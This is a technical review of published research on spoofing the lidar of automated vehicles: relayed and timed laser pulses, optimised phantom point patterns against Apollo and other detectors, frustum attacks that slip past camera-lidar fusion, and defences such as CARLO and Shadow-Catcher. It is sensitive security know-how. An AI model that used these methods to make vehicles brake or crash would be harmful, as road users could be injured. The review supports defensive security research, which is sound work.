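*Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (2015) describes how Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues attacked the ibeo LUX 3, a lidar that scans four stacked layers and can register up to three echoes per pulse. Its built-in tracker labels objects as cars, trucks, bikes, pedestrians or unknown. The researchers set the lidar up indoors, facing a wall 1 m away. When they relayed its pulses, it also reported echoes at 20 m and 50 m. By adding delay and sending several copies of each pulse, they made false walls appear at about 40, 50 and 70 m.

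The tracker labelled these false walls "unknown big" and sometimes "car". It did not follow them consistently, and gave one of them three new identity numbers in less than half a second. A planner that waits for an object to persist over several scans might have ignored that wall. In another run, the researchers varied the delay, and the tracked objects reversed direction between two frames.

No false points appeared nearer than 20 m. Petit and colleagues attribute this to a 64 ns delay in their cables and electronics, which they equate with 20 m. But the lidar halves the light's travel distance to calculate range, so 64 ns adds only about 10 m, and the rest remains unexplained. Distance was also a problem because, at 100 m, neighbouring pulses from the LUX 3 are about 1.5 m apart, so a small receiver would usually miss them.

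In IEEE Spectrum's *Researcher Hacks Self-driving Car Sensors*, Petit said that he could take the echoes of a fake car and "put them at any location I want". This claim went further than the paper's results, in which the false objects were copies of a wall, all at least 20 m away. *Practical cyber-attacks on autonomous vehicles*, a University of Twente thesis on the same lidar and camera, more modestly describes its experiments as proof-of-concept work in a lab.

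In *Illusion and Dazzle* (2017), Shin and colleagues placed false points between a lidar and a spoofer 12 m away by predicting the lidar's next shots. Their target, the Velodyne VLP-16, spins a column of sixteen lasers and fires them in a fixed rhythm. A spoofer that detects one shot can therefore wait almost a full firing period and send its pulse slightly before the next shot.

Sending more pulses never produced more than ten false points, all in a single row about 2° wide. The row was this wide because the VLP-16's receiver accepted light from an angle of about 2°, which let one fixed spoofer affect several successive laser shots. The lidar turns so little while a pulse is in flight that the receiver would need an angle of only 0.0048°. Narrowing the angle would reduce the number of false points but make the lidar less sensitive.

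Shin and colleagues argued that ten points could be enough. At 55 m, 2° spans 1.9 m, about the width of a car. Because 55 m is also the braking distance from 60 mph, a vehicle would have no time to check whether the points were real. But the researchers didn't test whether any software would recognise an object in the points, because Velodyne supplied no such software with its lidars.

They also blinded the lidar. A strong, steady light of the right wavelength erased everything in one sector of the scene, including a metal plate in front of the sensor. A weaker light produced randomly scattered points instead. When the strong light struck the lidar's curved glass cover at an angle, false points appeared in a different direction from the light, probably because the glass refracted or reflected it. An attacker in the next lane could in principle use this to put false points in the victim's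 lane, but would have little control over their shape.

### Blind replay against a learned detector

In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao and colleagues tried to make the lidar software of Baidu Apollo, an open-source self-driving system, recognize a phantom object about 5 m in front of the car, close enough to force an immediate reaction. With better equipment than Shin's group had, they could place false points in all sixteen rows of the VLP-16 over a width of 8°. They produced about 100 false points, of which about 60 were stable.

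They spoofed the lidar indoors, then copied the false points into point clouds that Baidu had recorded on roads in Sunnyvale, California, and ran Apollo on the result. They first tried the original points from Shin's group and their own, then placed their own points at 100 different angles around the car, and finally generated 100 random patterns of 160 points each, all 4 to 6 m away. Apollo did not report a false obstacle in any of these tests.

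Cao and colleagues suggest that the spoofer covers too little of the scene. A car 1.8 m wide spans about 15° at a distance of 7 m and can return a thousand points or more, so 100 spoofed points across 8° imitate it poorly. The mismatch is worse with a 64-row lidar, because it scans all its rows in about the same time as a 16-row model and the spoofer can't hit any more rows.

Still, some pattern could work even though a hundred random ones failed. Those failures only make it likely that fewer than about 3% of random patterns would work. If the successful ones are rare, an attacker has to search for them.

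### Searching for a pattern that works

The search depends on how Apollo processes a scan. Apollo first flattens the point cloud into an overhead grid of 512 × 512 cells and computes eight features for each cell, such as the number of points and their mean and maximum height. A neural network then assigns several values to each cell, two of which determine whether Apollo reports an obstacle. "Objectness" is the probability that the cell belongs to an obstacle, and "positiveness" is the confidence of the detection. Apollo keeps the cells with an objectness above 0.5, groups them into clusters, keeps the clusters with a mean positiveness above 0.1, and draws a box around each.

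Cao and colleagues wrote the attacker's task as an optimisation problem:

minimise L(x ⊕ t′; M), where t′ = Φ(T′) and T′ ∈ A.

Here M is the neural network and x is the grid of features from the real scene. T′ is the set of false points, Φ is the flattening step, and t′ is the grid Φ produces from the false points alone. ⊕ merges the two grids, and A is the set of patterns the spoofer can physically produce.

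Merging the grids takes more than adding their values, because the mean height of a merged cell isn't the sum of the two means. Suppose a cell contains three road points with a mean height of 0.1 m, and the attacker adds just one point at 1.3 m. The count rises from 3 to 4, the maximum height becomes 1.3 m, and the mean height quadruples to (3 × 0.1 + 1.3)/4 = 0.4 m.

The function L measures how far the network is from reporting an obstacle at the chosen spot:

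L = Σ (1 − positiveness × objectness) · w.

The sum runs over all cells. The weight w is largest at the target position and decreases away from it. L shrinks as both values approach 1 in the cells near the target, so minimising L helps the phantom pass both of Apollo's filters.

To define A, they recorded real spoofed patterns of 20, 40 and 60 points and worked out that a spoofer could move a pattern nearer or farther, rotate it around the lidar, and stretch or compress its height. The attacker therefore searches over only three numbers (an angle θ, a shift in distance τ and a height factor s), which gives him much less freedom than a digital attack would.

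Even with only three numbers, the search is difficult because L is bumpy at small scales and almost flat at large ones. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly steps in the direction that lowers L fastest. Small steps get stuck in the nearest dip, and large steps often go the wrong way because they follow the slope of a small bump. Cao and colleagues therefore ran gradient descent from each point on a grid of starting angles and distances covering the target area.

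They tested both methods on 300 scans from a 30-second drive, aiming for a phantom 2 to 8 m in front of the car. Averaged over the three point counts, plain gradient descent succeeded in 18.9% of attempts, and adding the grid of starting points raised this to 43.3%. The paper's introduction gives 30% for the plain method, with no explanation for the difference. The 75% in the abstract applies only to patterns of 60 points. Apollo labelled every successful phantom as a vehicle, even though L contains no term for object type.

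A pattern computed for one scan often worked on later ones. On the next 15 scans, about 1.5 seconds of driving, 60-point patterns succeeded more than 75% of the time on average. This test included only patterns that had already succeeded on their original scan, so the rate for an attack from scratch would be lower. Small variations in the laser signal also had little effect on success. When the researchers recorded the false points five more times and applied the same changes to them, the attacks succeeded 82% to 90% of the time. All of these tests used the same short drive, so they are weak evidence about other roads.

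One successful attack helps explain how Apollo could mistake so few false points for a vehicle. The spoofer added 20 points, but the detected object contained 283 because Apollo had grouped the false points with real reflections from the road. Such grouping is easier after the flattening step has discarded much of the height information, so Cao and colleagues suggest filtering out the ground before flattening.

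### Braking in the simulator

To find out how Apollo would drive, the researchers used Apollo's own simulator to feed it sequences of scans with successful phantoms. In one scene, a moving car went from 43 km/h to a standstill within one second. This takes a deceleration of about 12 m/s², or 1.2 g, which is more than most road cars can manage. The simulator has no physics engine and moves the car exactly as Apollo plans, so this is the braking Apollo planned, and a real car would have stopped later.

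In the other scene, a car waiting at a red light did not move after the light turned green. Apollo can steer around a stationary obstacle, but by default it needs at least 15 m to do so, and the phantom was much closer. This may be the more practical attack, because a stationary car is easier to keep in the beam.

Both scenes assume an attacker with white-box access to the network and the software around it. An attacker can download much of this for Apollo, but few companies publish their perception systems.

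### Real cars with few points

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, looked for an attack that works without such access. They computed 20 optimised patterns that fooled a newer version of Apollo, 5.0, but none worked on PointPillars or on PointRCNN, a detector that processes the points directly.

They were also puzzled that the earlier attack had succeeded with as few as 60 points, when a real car 5 to 8 m away returns about 2,000. They noticed that real cars sometimes return no more points than the spoofer can inject, because the cars are far away or mostly hidden behind something.

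The effect of distance follows from geometry. A lidar fires at fixed angles, so at twice the distance, half as many rows hit the car, and each row hits it half as often. The number of points therefore falls roughly with the square of the distance:

N(d) ≈ N(d₀) · (d₀/d)².

If a car 1.8 m wide returns 2,000 points at 10 m, the formula gives these rough figures:

| Distance | Points on the car | Width as seen from the lidar |
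|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 2,000 | 10.3° |
| 20 m | 500 | 5.2° |
| 40 m | 125 | 2.6° |
| 60 m | 56 | 1.7° |

A real car 60 m away returns about as many points as Cao's group could reliably inject. Detectors have to recognise cars at that distance, so their training data includes many sparse examples. It was unclear whether a detector would also accept so few points as a car close by, where a real one would return many more.

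Sun and colleagues tested this on KITTI, a public collection of road recordings. They took the points of 100 partly hidden cars and moved each set to 5 to 8 m in front of the lidar, with nothing in between. All three detectors still detected every car, and for 99.5% of the cars, the confidence score changed by less than 10%. They repeated the experiment with 100 cars that were originally more than 30 m away. The detectors again found all of them, and 99.5% of the scores changed by less than 7.5%. One pattern that fooled all three detectors had 38 points and was less than 5° wide.

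None of these point sets could come from a real car at the new position. A partly hidden car would have an object in front of it, and a fully visible car at that distance would return a dense set of points, with no gaps where laser pulses pass through.

Sun and colleagues give two reasons why the detectors miss this. First, convolutional networks respond mainly to local patterns, so they learn to infer a whole car from its visible part and may never connect that part with the object in front. Second, designers want a detector to recognise a car wherever it stands, so PointRCNN measures coordinates from the centre of each candidate box, and Apollo 5.0 leaves location out of its features. The second reason can't be the whole explanation, because the version of Apollo that Cao's group attacked included distance among its features, and their phantoms still fooled it.

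### An attack without access to the model

To exploit this weakness, an attacker needs only a collection of sparse point sets that resemble cars, not the model's gradients. Sun and colleagues built two collections of 100 sets each. They took the first from partly hidden cars in KITTI and made the second by scanning a 3D car model with a simulated lidar, varying the car's position and which parts were hidden. The sets contained at most 200 points because their improved spoofer could place up to that many stable points over a width of 10°.

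Because the spoofer is limited to a width of 10°, partly hidden cars are more useful to the attacker than distant ones. At 6 m, a whole car 1.8 m wide spans about 17°, which is too wide for this spoofer even if the car has few points. The visible part of a mostly hidden car can fit within the limit.

They added these patterns to about 15,000 KITTI scans, 5 to 8 m in front of the vehicle. An attempt succeeded if the detector reported a vehicle at the target location with a confidence above its default threshold. This is easier to satisfy than KITTI's own standard for detecting a car, which requires the predicted box to overlap the true one by more than 70%. They also shaped two patterns, of 140 and 47 points, with a real laser in the lab and added the recorded points to KITTI scans in the same way. The success rates were:

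| Detector | Computed patterns of about 60 points | Two patterns made with a real laser |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 5.0 | over 80% | 87.7% |
| PointPillars | 83.6% | 98.1% |
| PointRCNN | 88.3% | 74.9% |

The rates for computed patterns levelled off at around 85% with more than 80 points, although the paper elsewhere gives more than 95% for the full 200 points. The percentages for the laser patterns come from only two patterns, each tested on thousands of scans, so testing one or two more patterns could change them considerably.

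For comparison, Sun and colleagues also tested spoofed points without shaping them. These points were much more effective against Apollo 5.0 than against the other two detectors, a difference they attribute to the information Apollo loses when it flattens the point cloud. Cao's group had never fooled the earlier version of Apollo by blind replay, but it isn't clear that Apollo became easier to fool between versions, because Sun's group could also inject about twice as many points.

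The black-box attack still succeeded in around 70% of attempts when the patterns were randomly rescaled so that the points moved by about 10 cm on average. Its success rate fell faster against PointRCNN than against the other detectors, which suggests that a detector that processes the points directly depends more on their exact arrangement. Two defences from image recognition, tested on Apollo 5.0, could not stop the attack without making Apollo worse at detecting real vehicles.

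### Laser light and recorded scenes

Most of these success rates describe false points that researchers copied into recordings. The four studies divide the work like this:

| Study | With a real laser and lidar | In recordings or simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Petit and colleagues | False walls at 20 m and beyond, with labels from the lidar's own tracker | Nothing |
| Shin and colleagues | Up to ten points, some nearer than the spoofer | Nothing, and no object recognition |
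| Cao and colleagues | About 100 points, 60 of them stable | All tests of the detector and both driving scenes |
| Sun and colleagues | Up to 200 stable points and two shaped patterns | All tests of the detectors |

Only Petit's group both sent laser light into a lidar and had software classify the result live. That software was the manufacturer's tracker, whose inner workings are undocumented, so the experiment provides little evidence about learned detectors.

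Copying false points into a recording skips the hardest part of the attack, which is keeping a laser aimed at a small sensor on a moving car. On a road, some points will drop out as the attacker's aim wanders, but in the recording they all appear in every scan. Cao's and Sun's groups both acknowledge this limitation and leave road tests to future work. Shin's group confirmed that its spoofing worked outdoors in sunlight, but with a stationary lidar.

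Cao's group also recorded its false points with a 16-row lidar but added them to scans from a 64-row model. Sun's group could place real points only to within about 10 cm, so it made only two finely shaped patterns. Its test with randomly rescaled patterns suggests that this precision is sufficient, but the test resized each pattern as a whole, while a real spoofer may also scatter individual points.

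### A weakness of the sensor or of the model

The sensor is at fault in every case, because the attack needs a lidar that accepts outside light, but the detector also affects whether the attack succeeds. Blind replay failed against Apollo, while optimised patterns of 60 points succeeded about 75% of the time. The spoofer was no more powerful in the second test and only the arrangement of the points had changed, so the difference in success must come from the detector. By accepting 60 points in place of 2,000, the detector also reduces the number of points the attacker has to inject by a factor of about 33.

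The optimised patterns and the sparse cars exploit different flaws, however. All 20 optimised patterns failed to transfer, which suggests that each relies on the quirks of one network, and a manufacturer might defeat such a pattern by changing the network. The sparse cars fooled three detectors with quite different designs, and the attack succeeded more often as PointPillars and PointRCNN became more accurate during training.

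A detector that ignored sparse patterns to avoid false cars would also miss real ones. Sun and colleagues retrained PointPillars and PointRCNN on scans that contained false cars. The attack's success rate fell from 83.6% to 70.1% on PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% on PointRCNN, but both detectors' accuracy on the hardest category of real cars, which includes the most heavily hidden ones, dropped by more than 10%.

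The rest of the point cloud can distinguish a real car with few lidar points from a false one. A partly hidden car has something in front of it. When a phantom is in open view, the lidar still registers the road behind it, which a solid car would block. The detectors received these points but made too little use of them. This is a weakness of the models, and Sun and colleagues based two defences on it.

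That weakness matters most when the attacker can inject only a few points. Sun and colleagues concede that a model arguably could not distinguish a false car made of around 1,500 well-placed points from a real one. Later spoofers inject thousands of points, so an attacker using one may no longer need a detector that accepts sparse cars.

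## Checks on physical consistency, and attacks that pass them (2020 to 2026)

From 2020 on, researchers built checks for physical signs a phantom usually lacks: a solid body that blocks light, a shadow in the point cloud, and smooth movement from one scan to the next. Most checks worked well against the attack their designers had in mind, a sparse phantom on open road 5 to 8 m ahead. Then a group led from Duke University placed the false points behind a real car, where they often passed the checks and also fooled detectors that combine lidar with a camera.

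### Pulses that pass through a car

Sun and colleagues published the first of these checks, CARLO, in the same paper as their attack with sparse car shapes. CARLO tests each box that the detector reports. The space between the sensor and each lidar point must be empty, while the space behind the point is unknown. Pulses stop at the near side of a real car, so most of its box lies in unknown space. When a phantom has only 60 points, most of the pulses aimed at its box reach the road behind it, so the box must be largely empty.

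The thorough version of the test divides the box into cells 25 cm wide and computes

f = (cells known to be empty) / (all cells in the box).

On KITTI's training scans and 600 computed phantoms, the values of f for real and false cars did not overlap, even with realistic errors in the boxes. But the test takes about 100 ms per car, which is as long as KITTI's lidar needs for a whole scan. A faster test takes 5 ms and only counts points:

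g = (points behind the box) / (all points in the viewing cone of the box).

The viewing cone is the part of space that the lidar scans through the box, including the space in front of and behind the box. If 60 false points have 540 road points behind them, g is 540/600 = 0.9, whereas a real car should have a low value. Points on the road surface make real and false cars harder to tell apart, so CARLO uses g to decide the clear cases and computes f only for the rest. This reduces the average time to 8.5 ms per car.

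CARLO cut the success rate of attacks using 200 false points from more than 95% to less than 9.5%. It detected about 95% of the phantoms, and at least 99.5% of the objects it rejected were false. Every test scan contained a phantom, so CARLO may have wrongly rejected a real object in up to about one scan in 200, or once every 20 seconds at ten scans per second. All the real cars that CARLO rejected were at least 40 m away.

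Distance also makes phantoms harder to detect. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, rebuilt CARLO and confirmed that it works at close range, but at 30 m phantoms succeeded about as often with CARLO as without it. A real car returns only about 220 points at that distance, so a spoofer that injects 200 can nearly match it.

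Attackers can also use CARLO's check to hide real cars. False points placed behind a real car make it look as if the lidar's pulses had passed through the car, so CARLO rejects it as fake. With up to 200 points in no particular pattern, this worked on over 40% of cars 50 m away. Without CARLO, these points would not have made the cars disappear in this way.

### The scene as the lidar views it

Sun and colleagues' second defence, sequential view fusion (SVF), changes the detector to rely more on the front view, the scene as seen from the lidar. In this view, a partly hidden car appears right next to the object that hides it, so a network can connect the two more easily. A sparse phantom also stands out because its points are scattered among points from the background.

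Adding the front view to a detector doesn't by itself stop the attack. Sun and colleagues rebuilt two existing designs that combine it with other views, and the attack succeeded against both as often as against the original PointPillars, because the 3D or overhead data dominated the result. SVF therefore forces the detector to use the front view. A separate network takes only that view as input and gives each point a probability of belonging to a vehicle. An ordinary detector then receives the points and their scores.

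SVF reduced the attack success rate to less than 4.5% with 200 points, and to about 2.3% on average. It also made the detectors slightly worse at ordinary detection. For cars that were moderately difficult to detect, average precision, a standard measure of accuracy, fell from 76.9% to 74.1% for PointPillars and from 78.6% to 76.6% for PointRCNN. A manufacturer would have to retrain its detector to use SVF, while CARLO can be added to an existing one.

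Both defences also defeated an attacker who knew how they worked. Against CARLO, the attacker searched for a phantom that the detector would enclose in as small a box as possible, since a small box contains less empty space. Against SVF, the attacker tried to raise the front-view scores of the spoofed points, but no phantom reached an average of 0.2, compared with about 0.73 for real vehicles.

However, these tests were fairly weak, because the attacker could only rotate a finished pattern around the lidar and move it nearer or farther. Sun and colleagues say the attack failed against CARLO because such movements hardly change the size of the box. An attacker who can place each point separately has far more patterns to try.

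### Missing shadows

Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) found in *Shadow-Catcher* that CARLO, which was designed for cars, works poorly on pedestrians. A pedestrian's box is so small that a few points fill most of it. Even with only 60 points, most of their false pedestrians had an f of zero. A spoofer may not need a sparse phantom anyway, because a real pedestrian in KITTI returns only 206 points on average.

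Shadow-Catcher looks at the ground behind the object instead. Hau and colleagues first examined 607 objects in 120 KITTI scans by hand and found a shadow behind 98.3% of them. The length of the shadow follows from similar triangles. For a lidar at height H and an object of height h whose far side is at distance d, it is

l = d · h / (H − h).

With the lidar 1.8 m above the road, a child 1.2 m tall at a distance of 10 m leaves a shadow 10 × 1.2/0.6 = 20 m long. The shadow should in principle contain no points, but its predicted outline is imprecise, and taller objects behind the child can return points from above it. Shadow-Catcher therefore checks only a 20 cm layer just above the ground. It scores each point in this layer, giving the most weight to points close to the object and near the middle of the shadow, and the least to points at the edge. If the total score is too high, it marks the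 object as suspicious.

Hau and colleagues added false cars, pedestrians and cyclists to 600 KITTI scans. Shadow-Catcher detected 94% of the false objects and raised a false alarm for 6.9% of real ones. It took between 3 and 21 ms per object on average. Hau and colleagues describe it as more than twice as fast as CARLO, but they compare it with CARLO's slow test, which takes 100 ms, while CARLO as a whole takes 8.5 ms per car.

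The accuracy figures for Shadow-Catcher are probably optimistic. Hau and colleagues took the bounding boxes from KITTI's labels, while a vehicle would have to use the less exact boxes from its own detector. Hallyburton and colleagues add that the settings had been tuned on the test data. When they rebuilt Shadow-Catcher and ran it with a real detector, it did worse than Hau and colleagues had reported.

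An attacker can also exploit a check that relies on shadows by putting false points into a real pedestrian's shadow, so that the vehicle takes the pedestrian for a phantom. To prevent this, Shadow-Catcher runs a second test on every suspicious shadow. The road behind a phantom returns many dense clusters of points, whereas the shadow of a real object under attack is still mostly empty. Hau and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the test's exact decision boundary and could place points anywhere. Such an attacker still needed at least 200 points to make a typical real object pass for a phantom.

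Hau and colleagues did not run a similar test with an attacker who gives the phantom a convincing shadow. An attacker can do this because a lidar normally keeps only the strongest echo of each pulse, so each false point replaces the true point behind it. Enough false points remove the road from the scan and leave a gap that looks like a shadow. In KITTI, a 2 m by 2 m patch of road returned 859 points on average at 5 to 10 m from the lidar, but only 196 at 15 to 20 m. A spoofer limited to 200 points could remove the farther patch but not the nearer one. Hau and colleagues therefore claim protection only up to 10 m, and they concede that no defence would work against a spoofer that matches the lidar's point density.

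### Objects without a past

A phantom object that appears in a single scan leaves no trace in the earlier ones. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) uses this fact in a check called 3D-TC2. A neural network takes the previous 20 scans, about one second of driving in their data, and predicts an overhead map of the next one, with each cell labeled as vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian, other object or background. If the detector then reports a car where most cells on the predicted map are background, 3D-TC2 flags the car as false.

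To test 3D-TC2, You and colleagues added one false object about 8 m ahead in each of 362 scans from nuScenes, another public collection of road recordings. It caught 98% of the false cars with both detectors they used, PointPillars and SECOND, but only 57% of the false pedestrians with PointPillars and 47% with SECOND.

For cyclists the figures were 95% and 46%. Even the 95% is less impressive than it looks, because in normal scans only about 1% of the cells inside nearby cyclists' boxes had the right label. A check that seldom predicts a cyclist will easily flag false cyclists, but it is likely to flag real ones too.

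The reported speed of 41 scans per second comes from adding a measured time of about 5 ms for the comparison step to network run times taken from the papers that introduced the networks. This total assumes PointPillars. With SECOND, which takes 50 ms, the same sum gives about 18 scans per second.

Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *ADoPT*, argued that boxes are the weak part of all these checks, since detectors often draw them badly around small or distant objects. ADoPT works on the points directly. It proceeds in four steps:

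1. It estimates how each point moved between two scans. A small network, fitted afresh to each pair of scans, finds the movement that best lines them up, with a penalty if neighbouring points move apart.
2. It uses these movements to shift ten earlier scans to where their points should be now, and merges them with the new scan.
3. It groups all the points into clusters and removes every cluster that contains an old point.
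4. It treats a large enough remainder as a sign of spoofing, because those points have no predecessors.

Without the penalty in the first step, the alignment would move real points on nearby objects towards the phantom to account for its false points.

ADoPT caught 95% to 98% of dense phantoms, including pedestrians and cyclists, and 85% of sparse false cars. However, Cho and colleagues chose one pair of clustering settings for dense attacks and another for sparse attacks, based on how well each pair performed, and on the road the type of attack isn't known in advance.

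ADoPT also takes 2.1 seconds to warn of a phantom. A car at 50 km/h travels 29 m in that time, so a warning about a phantom 8 m ahead comes too late to prevent braking. A coarser version takes 0.7 seconds and keeps about 87% of the original accuracy.

Neither motion check was tested against a phantom that lasts for several scans, or against an attacker who adapts to the check. You et al. assume an attacker with full knowledge of 3D-TC2, but the phantoms in their experiment do not exploit that knowledge. An obvious way for an attacker to adapt is to make the phantom appear far away and approach at a plausible speed, which gives it a history across scans. Cho et al. suggest that ADoPT could prevent this history from building up by deleting false points as soon as it finds them, but at its present speed, another 20 scans would arrive before it finished processing the first.

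### How far the results carry over

The designers' own figures, with false alarms for 3D-TC2 taken from Cho and colleagues' later comparison, are as follows:

| Check | Phantoms caught | False alarms | Time | Attacker who knew the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | About 95% of cars | At most 0.5% of rejected objects were real | 8.5 ms per car | Failed, but could only move whole patterns |
| SVF | All but about 2% of attacks on average | Slightly lower accuracy on real cars | Runs as part of the detector | Failed, with the same restriction |
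| Shadow-Catcher | 94% | 6.9% of real objects | 3 to 21 ms per object | Needed at least 200 points to discredit a typical real object |
| 3D-TC2 | 98% of cars, about half of pedestrians | 16% to 21% of scans | 24 ms per scan | Not tested |
| ADoPT | 95% to 98% if dense, 85% if sparse | 4.5% to 9.3% of scans | 2.1 s per scan | Not tested |

CARLO did much worse in Cho and colleagues' comparison on nuScenes. It raised an alarm for 47% of normal scans and 48% to 49% of scans with a dense phantom, so its alarms were almost useless for detecting these phantoms.

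Hallyburton and colleagues had rebuilt CARLO and got results consistent with the original, but they used KITTI, as Sun and colleagues had. KITTI's lidar has 64 rows, while the one in nuScenes has 32. CARLO's thresholds depend on how many pulses pass through a box, so thresholds set for one lidar may not work for another.

Part of the gap also comes from counting. Cho and colleagues counted an alarm anywhere in a scan as one false alarm, while the earlier papers judged each object separately. If a scan contains ten objects and the check wrongly flags each with a probability of 6%, the chance of at least one false alarm is

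1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 46%.

This means that the 6.9% for Shadow-Catcher and the 4.5% for ADoPT are not comparable. CARLO still falls short, because a vehicle has to deal with all the objects in a scan.

All of these checks except SVF leave open what the vehicle should do after an alarm. If it ignores flagged objects, a false alarm can make it drive into a real pedestrian. For example, a child who runs out from behind a parked van could be flagged because, like a phantom, the child has no history in the scans. You et al. recommend avoiding the collision anyway, because their detection isn't perfect. But if the vehicle brakes for a phantom that it has correctly flagged, the attack has still succeeded.

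### False points behind a real car

Combining lidar with a camera seems to be a better defense, since a lidar phantom on an open road has no counterpart in the camera image. Hallyburton and colleagues tested this with four detectors that use both sensors. Against three of them, ordinary phantoms generally succeeded in less than 5% of attempts. The fourth, EPNet, was easier to fool, but even without an attack, nearly 40% of the objects it reported in KITTI scans were false.

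They then found a way around fusion that needs no attack on the camera. A camera measures the direction of an object but not its distance. A point X metres to the side, Y metres up and Z metres ahead appears in the image at

(u, v) = (F · X/Z, F · Y/Z),

where F is the camera's focal length. If X, Y and Z all double, u and v stay the same. All the places that could produce a given box in the image therefore form a pyramid that starts at the camera and widens with distance. Its technical name is a frustum, hence "frustum attack".

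The attacker places false points inside the frustum of a real car that the camera detects. For example, a car 1.8 m wide at a distance of 25 m has a frustum that is 1.8 × 32/25 ≈ 2.3 m wide at 32 m, which is enough room for a second car. False points at 32 m project onto the same part of the image as the real car, so they match the camera detection in direction, and the detector may accept the distance they give.

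In one simulated example, the real car was 25 m away and returned 238 points. Hallyburton and colleagues added 20 points in a random pattern centred 7 m behind it. Frustum PointNet, a detector that looks for exactly one object in each frustum, then reported the car at the false position instead of the true one. In general, points scattered at random within the frustum worked about as well as points copied from real cars, so this attack, unlike earlier ones, doesn't depend on shaping the points precisely.

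The shadow of the real car also explains why the phantom passes the physical checks. Pulses that hit the real car don't reach the road behind it, so CARLO finds few points beyond the phantom's box and little evidence that the box is empty. In the front view, the false points lie among those of a real vehicle, which is consistent with SVF's assumptions. Shadow-Catcher checks for road points behind the phantom, but the real car already hides much of the road there.

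Hallyburton and colleagues ran nearly 25,000 simulated attacks against each of these three checks. Of the attacks that fooled a detector, 92% to 100% still worked with CARLO in place, depending on the detector, and 90% still worked against PointPillars with SVF. With the four fusion detectors, 58% to 91% got past Shadow-Catcher, which also rejected 64% to 97% of the real objects. The team did not test a fourth defence, LIFE, which compares camera and lidar data directly. Its designers had already conceded that it misses false points behind or very near real objects.

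In all of these tests, the phantom was 5 to 16 m *behind* the real car. A phantom in front would also match the camera image and be more likely to cause emergency braking. It should be easier to catch, though, because pulses would pass through it and hit the real car, which is what CARLO checks for. A phantom behind the car is well hidden, but a vehicle that still detects the real car has to slow down for that car anyway, so the phantom is dangerous mainly when it replaces the real car or seems to move.

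The paper's main result is that nearly all cars 15 to 40 m away were "attackable" in more than 75 million simulated attacks on seven detectors. A car counted as attackable if at least one of many combinations of distance and number of points, from 2 to 200, produced a false object. An attacker on the road can't try every combination on the same scan and keep the best. Still, the minimum number of points needed averaged below 20 for nearly all detectors, far fewer than a spoofer that can inject 200 has available.

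The group also tried the attack with a real lidar. They placed the spoofer behind a parked car, just high enough for its light to reach the lidar over the roof, and moved the false points nearer and farther at will. The attack also worked while the car between them was moving, but the lidar and the spoofer never moved. Later groups worked on aiming at a moving vehicle.

*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, by You, Xu and Demetriou (2026), uses the word "frustum" for a different attack, which hides a real object by removing or shifting its lidar points. Here a frustum is a 1°-wide slice of the lidar's view. They measured how much each part of a car contributes to its detection, averaged over thousands of scans, and found that the edges matter most. When they attacked the most important slices first, they needed 30 slices to stop PointPillars from detecting any of the cars in KITTI, compared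 with 50 when they chose slices at random. They changed only recorded data, and the detectors used lidar alone. In a vehicle that combines lidar with a camera, the camera would still see the car.

### Deceiving the camera and the lidar together

An attacker could instead create the same phantom in both the camera and the lidar, so that he no longer needs a real car in the right place. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) proposes using an infrared projection to make the camera detect an object while a second device injects matching points into the lidar. To line the two up, the attacker has to know how the sensors are mounted relative to each other. Both signals must also arrive within the tens of milliseconds that separate the sensors' measurements, and he has to keep adjusting the projection as the vehicle moves.

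The experiment simulated the attack without building any part of it. An image of a car or pedestrian was pasted into each of 400 KITTI camera pictures, and a cluster of points was added at the corresponding place in the lidar scan, 20 to 40 m ahead. The detector reported 88% of the false cars and 83% of the false pedestrians, 342 of the 400 false objects in total.

The simulation assumes that both physical attacks succeed perfectly, and it leaves out sunlight, the surface that the pattern falls on and the movement of the vehicle. It is also hard to tell how much the camera attack contributed, because the detector was based on PointPillars, which Sun and colleagues had fooled in 84% of attempts with lidar points alone. The experiment makes it plausible that fusion offers little protection once both sensors are wrong in the same way, but it does not show how hard it is to make both sensors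 wrong in that way.

Work from 2025 takes another route and misaligns the timestamps of the sensors. Fusion assumes that a camera image and a lidar scan with the same timestamp show the same moment. If the lidar data is one scan late, at ten scans per second, a car that approaches at 20 m/s appears 2 m from its current position. For a car 4.5 m long, the late box and the correct one then overlap by only

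(4.5 − 2)/(4.5 + 2) ≈ 38%,

well below KITTI's threshold of 70%.

Every measurement in such an attack is genuine, so a check for shadows or occlusion within a single scan would not detect it. But the attacker needs access to the vehicle's internal network to delay the data or change its timestamps, so protecting the network and authenticating the timestamps should help.

### From a false detection to a wrong manoeuvre

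Nearly all the success rates so far are for single scans, but a vehicle brakes for an object only after a tracker has linked detections over time and the planner has decided that the object matters.

Tracking can weaken an attack or strengthen it. Suppose a tracker accepts a new object once the detector has reported it in at least three of five scans. If the attack fools the detector in 30% of scans, independently each time, the tracker has a 16% chance of accepting the fake object. At 80% per scan, the chance is 94%. Real scans aren't independent, because a pattern that works once tends to work on the next few scans too, as Cao's group found with Apollo.

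An established track is harder to change. Hallyburton and colleagues built a tracker around a Kalman filter that accepts a new detection only if the residual passes a chi-squared test with a 99% threshold. For a single coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the threshold allows a deviation of about 1.3 m. A car that suddenly jumps back by 7 m would fail the test, but if it drifts back in small steps, each accepted detection shifts the next prediction, so the following step can go farther.

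They tried this in two simulated scenes. In the first, a car stood 35 m away across an intersection. Over two seconds, they injected ten clusters of 65 points that started behind the car and moved towards the vehicle under attack. The detector and the tracker accepted eight of the clusters, and the tracker predicted a collision in just over a second. In the second scene, one car followed another on a highway at the same speed. Five false clusters within one second made the car in front seem to accelerate away, which would lead adaptive cruise control to speed up and close the real gap.

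A third test used Baidu Apollo, which fuses camera and lidar data. This time the phantom appeared in front of the real car, and Apollo made an emergency stop in the middle of the lane. Hallyburton and colleagues recorded a normal drive, added the false points, ran Apollo on the result and replayed its commands in the simulator. Because the sensor data was recorded, it couldn't change when Apollo braked.

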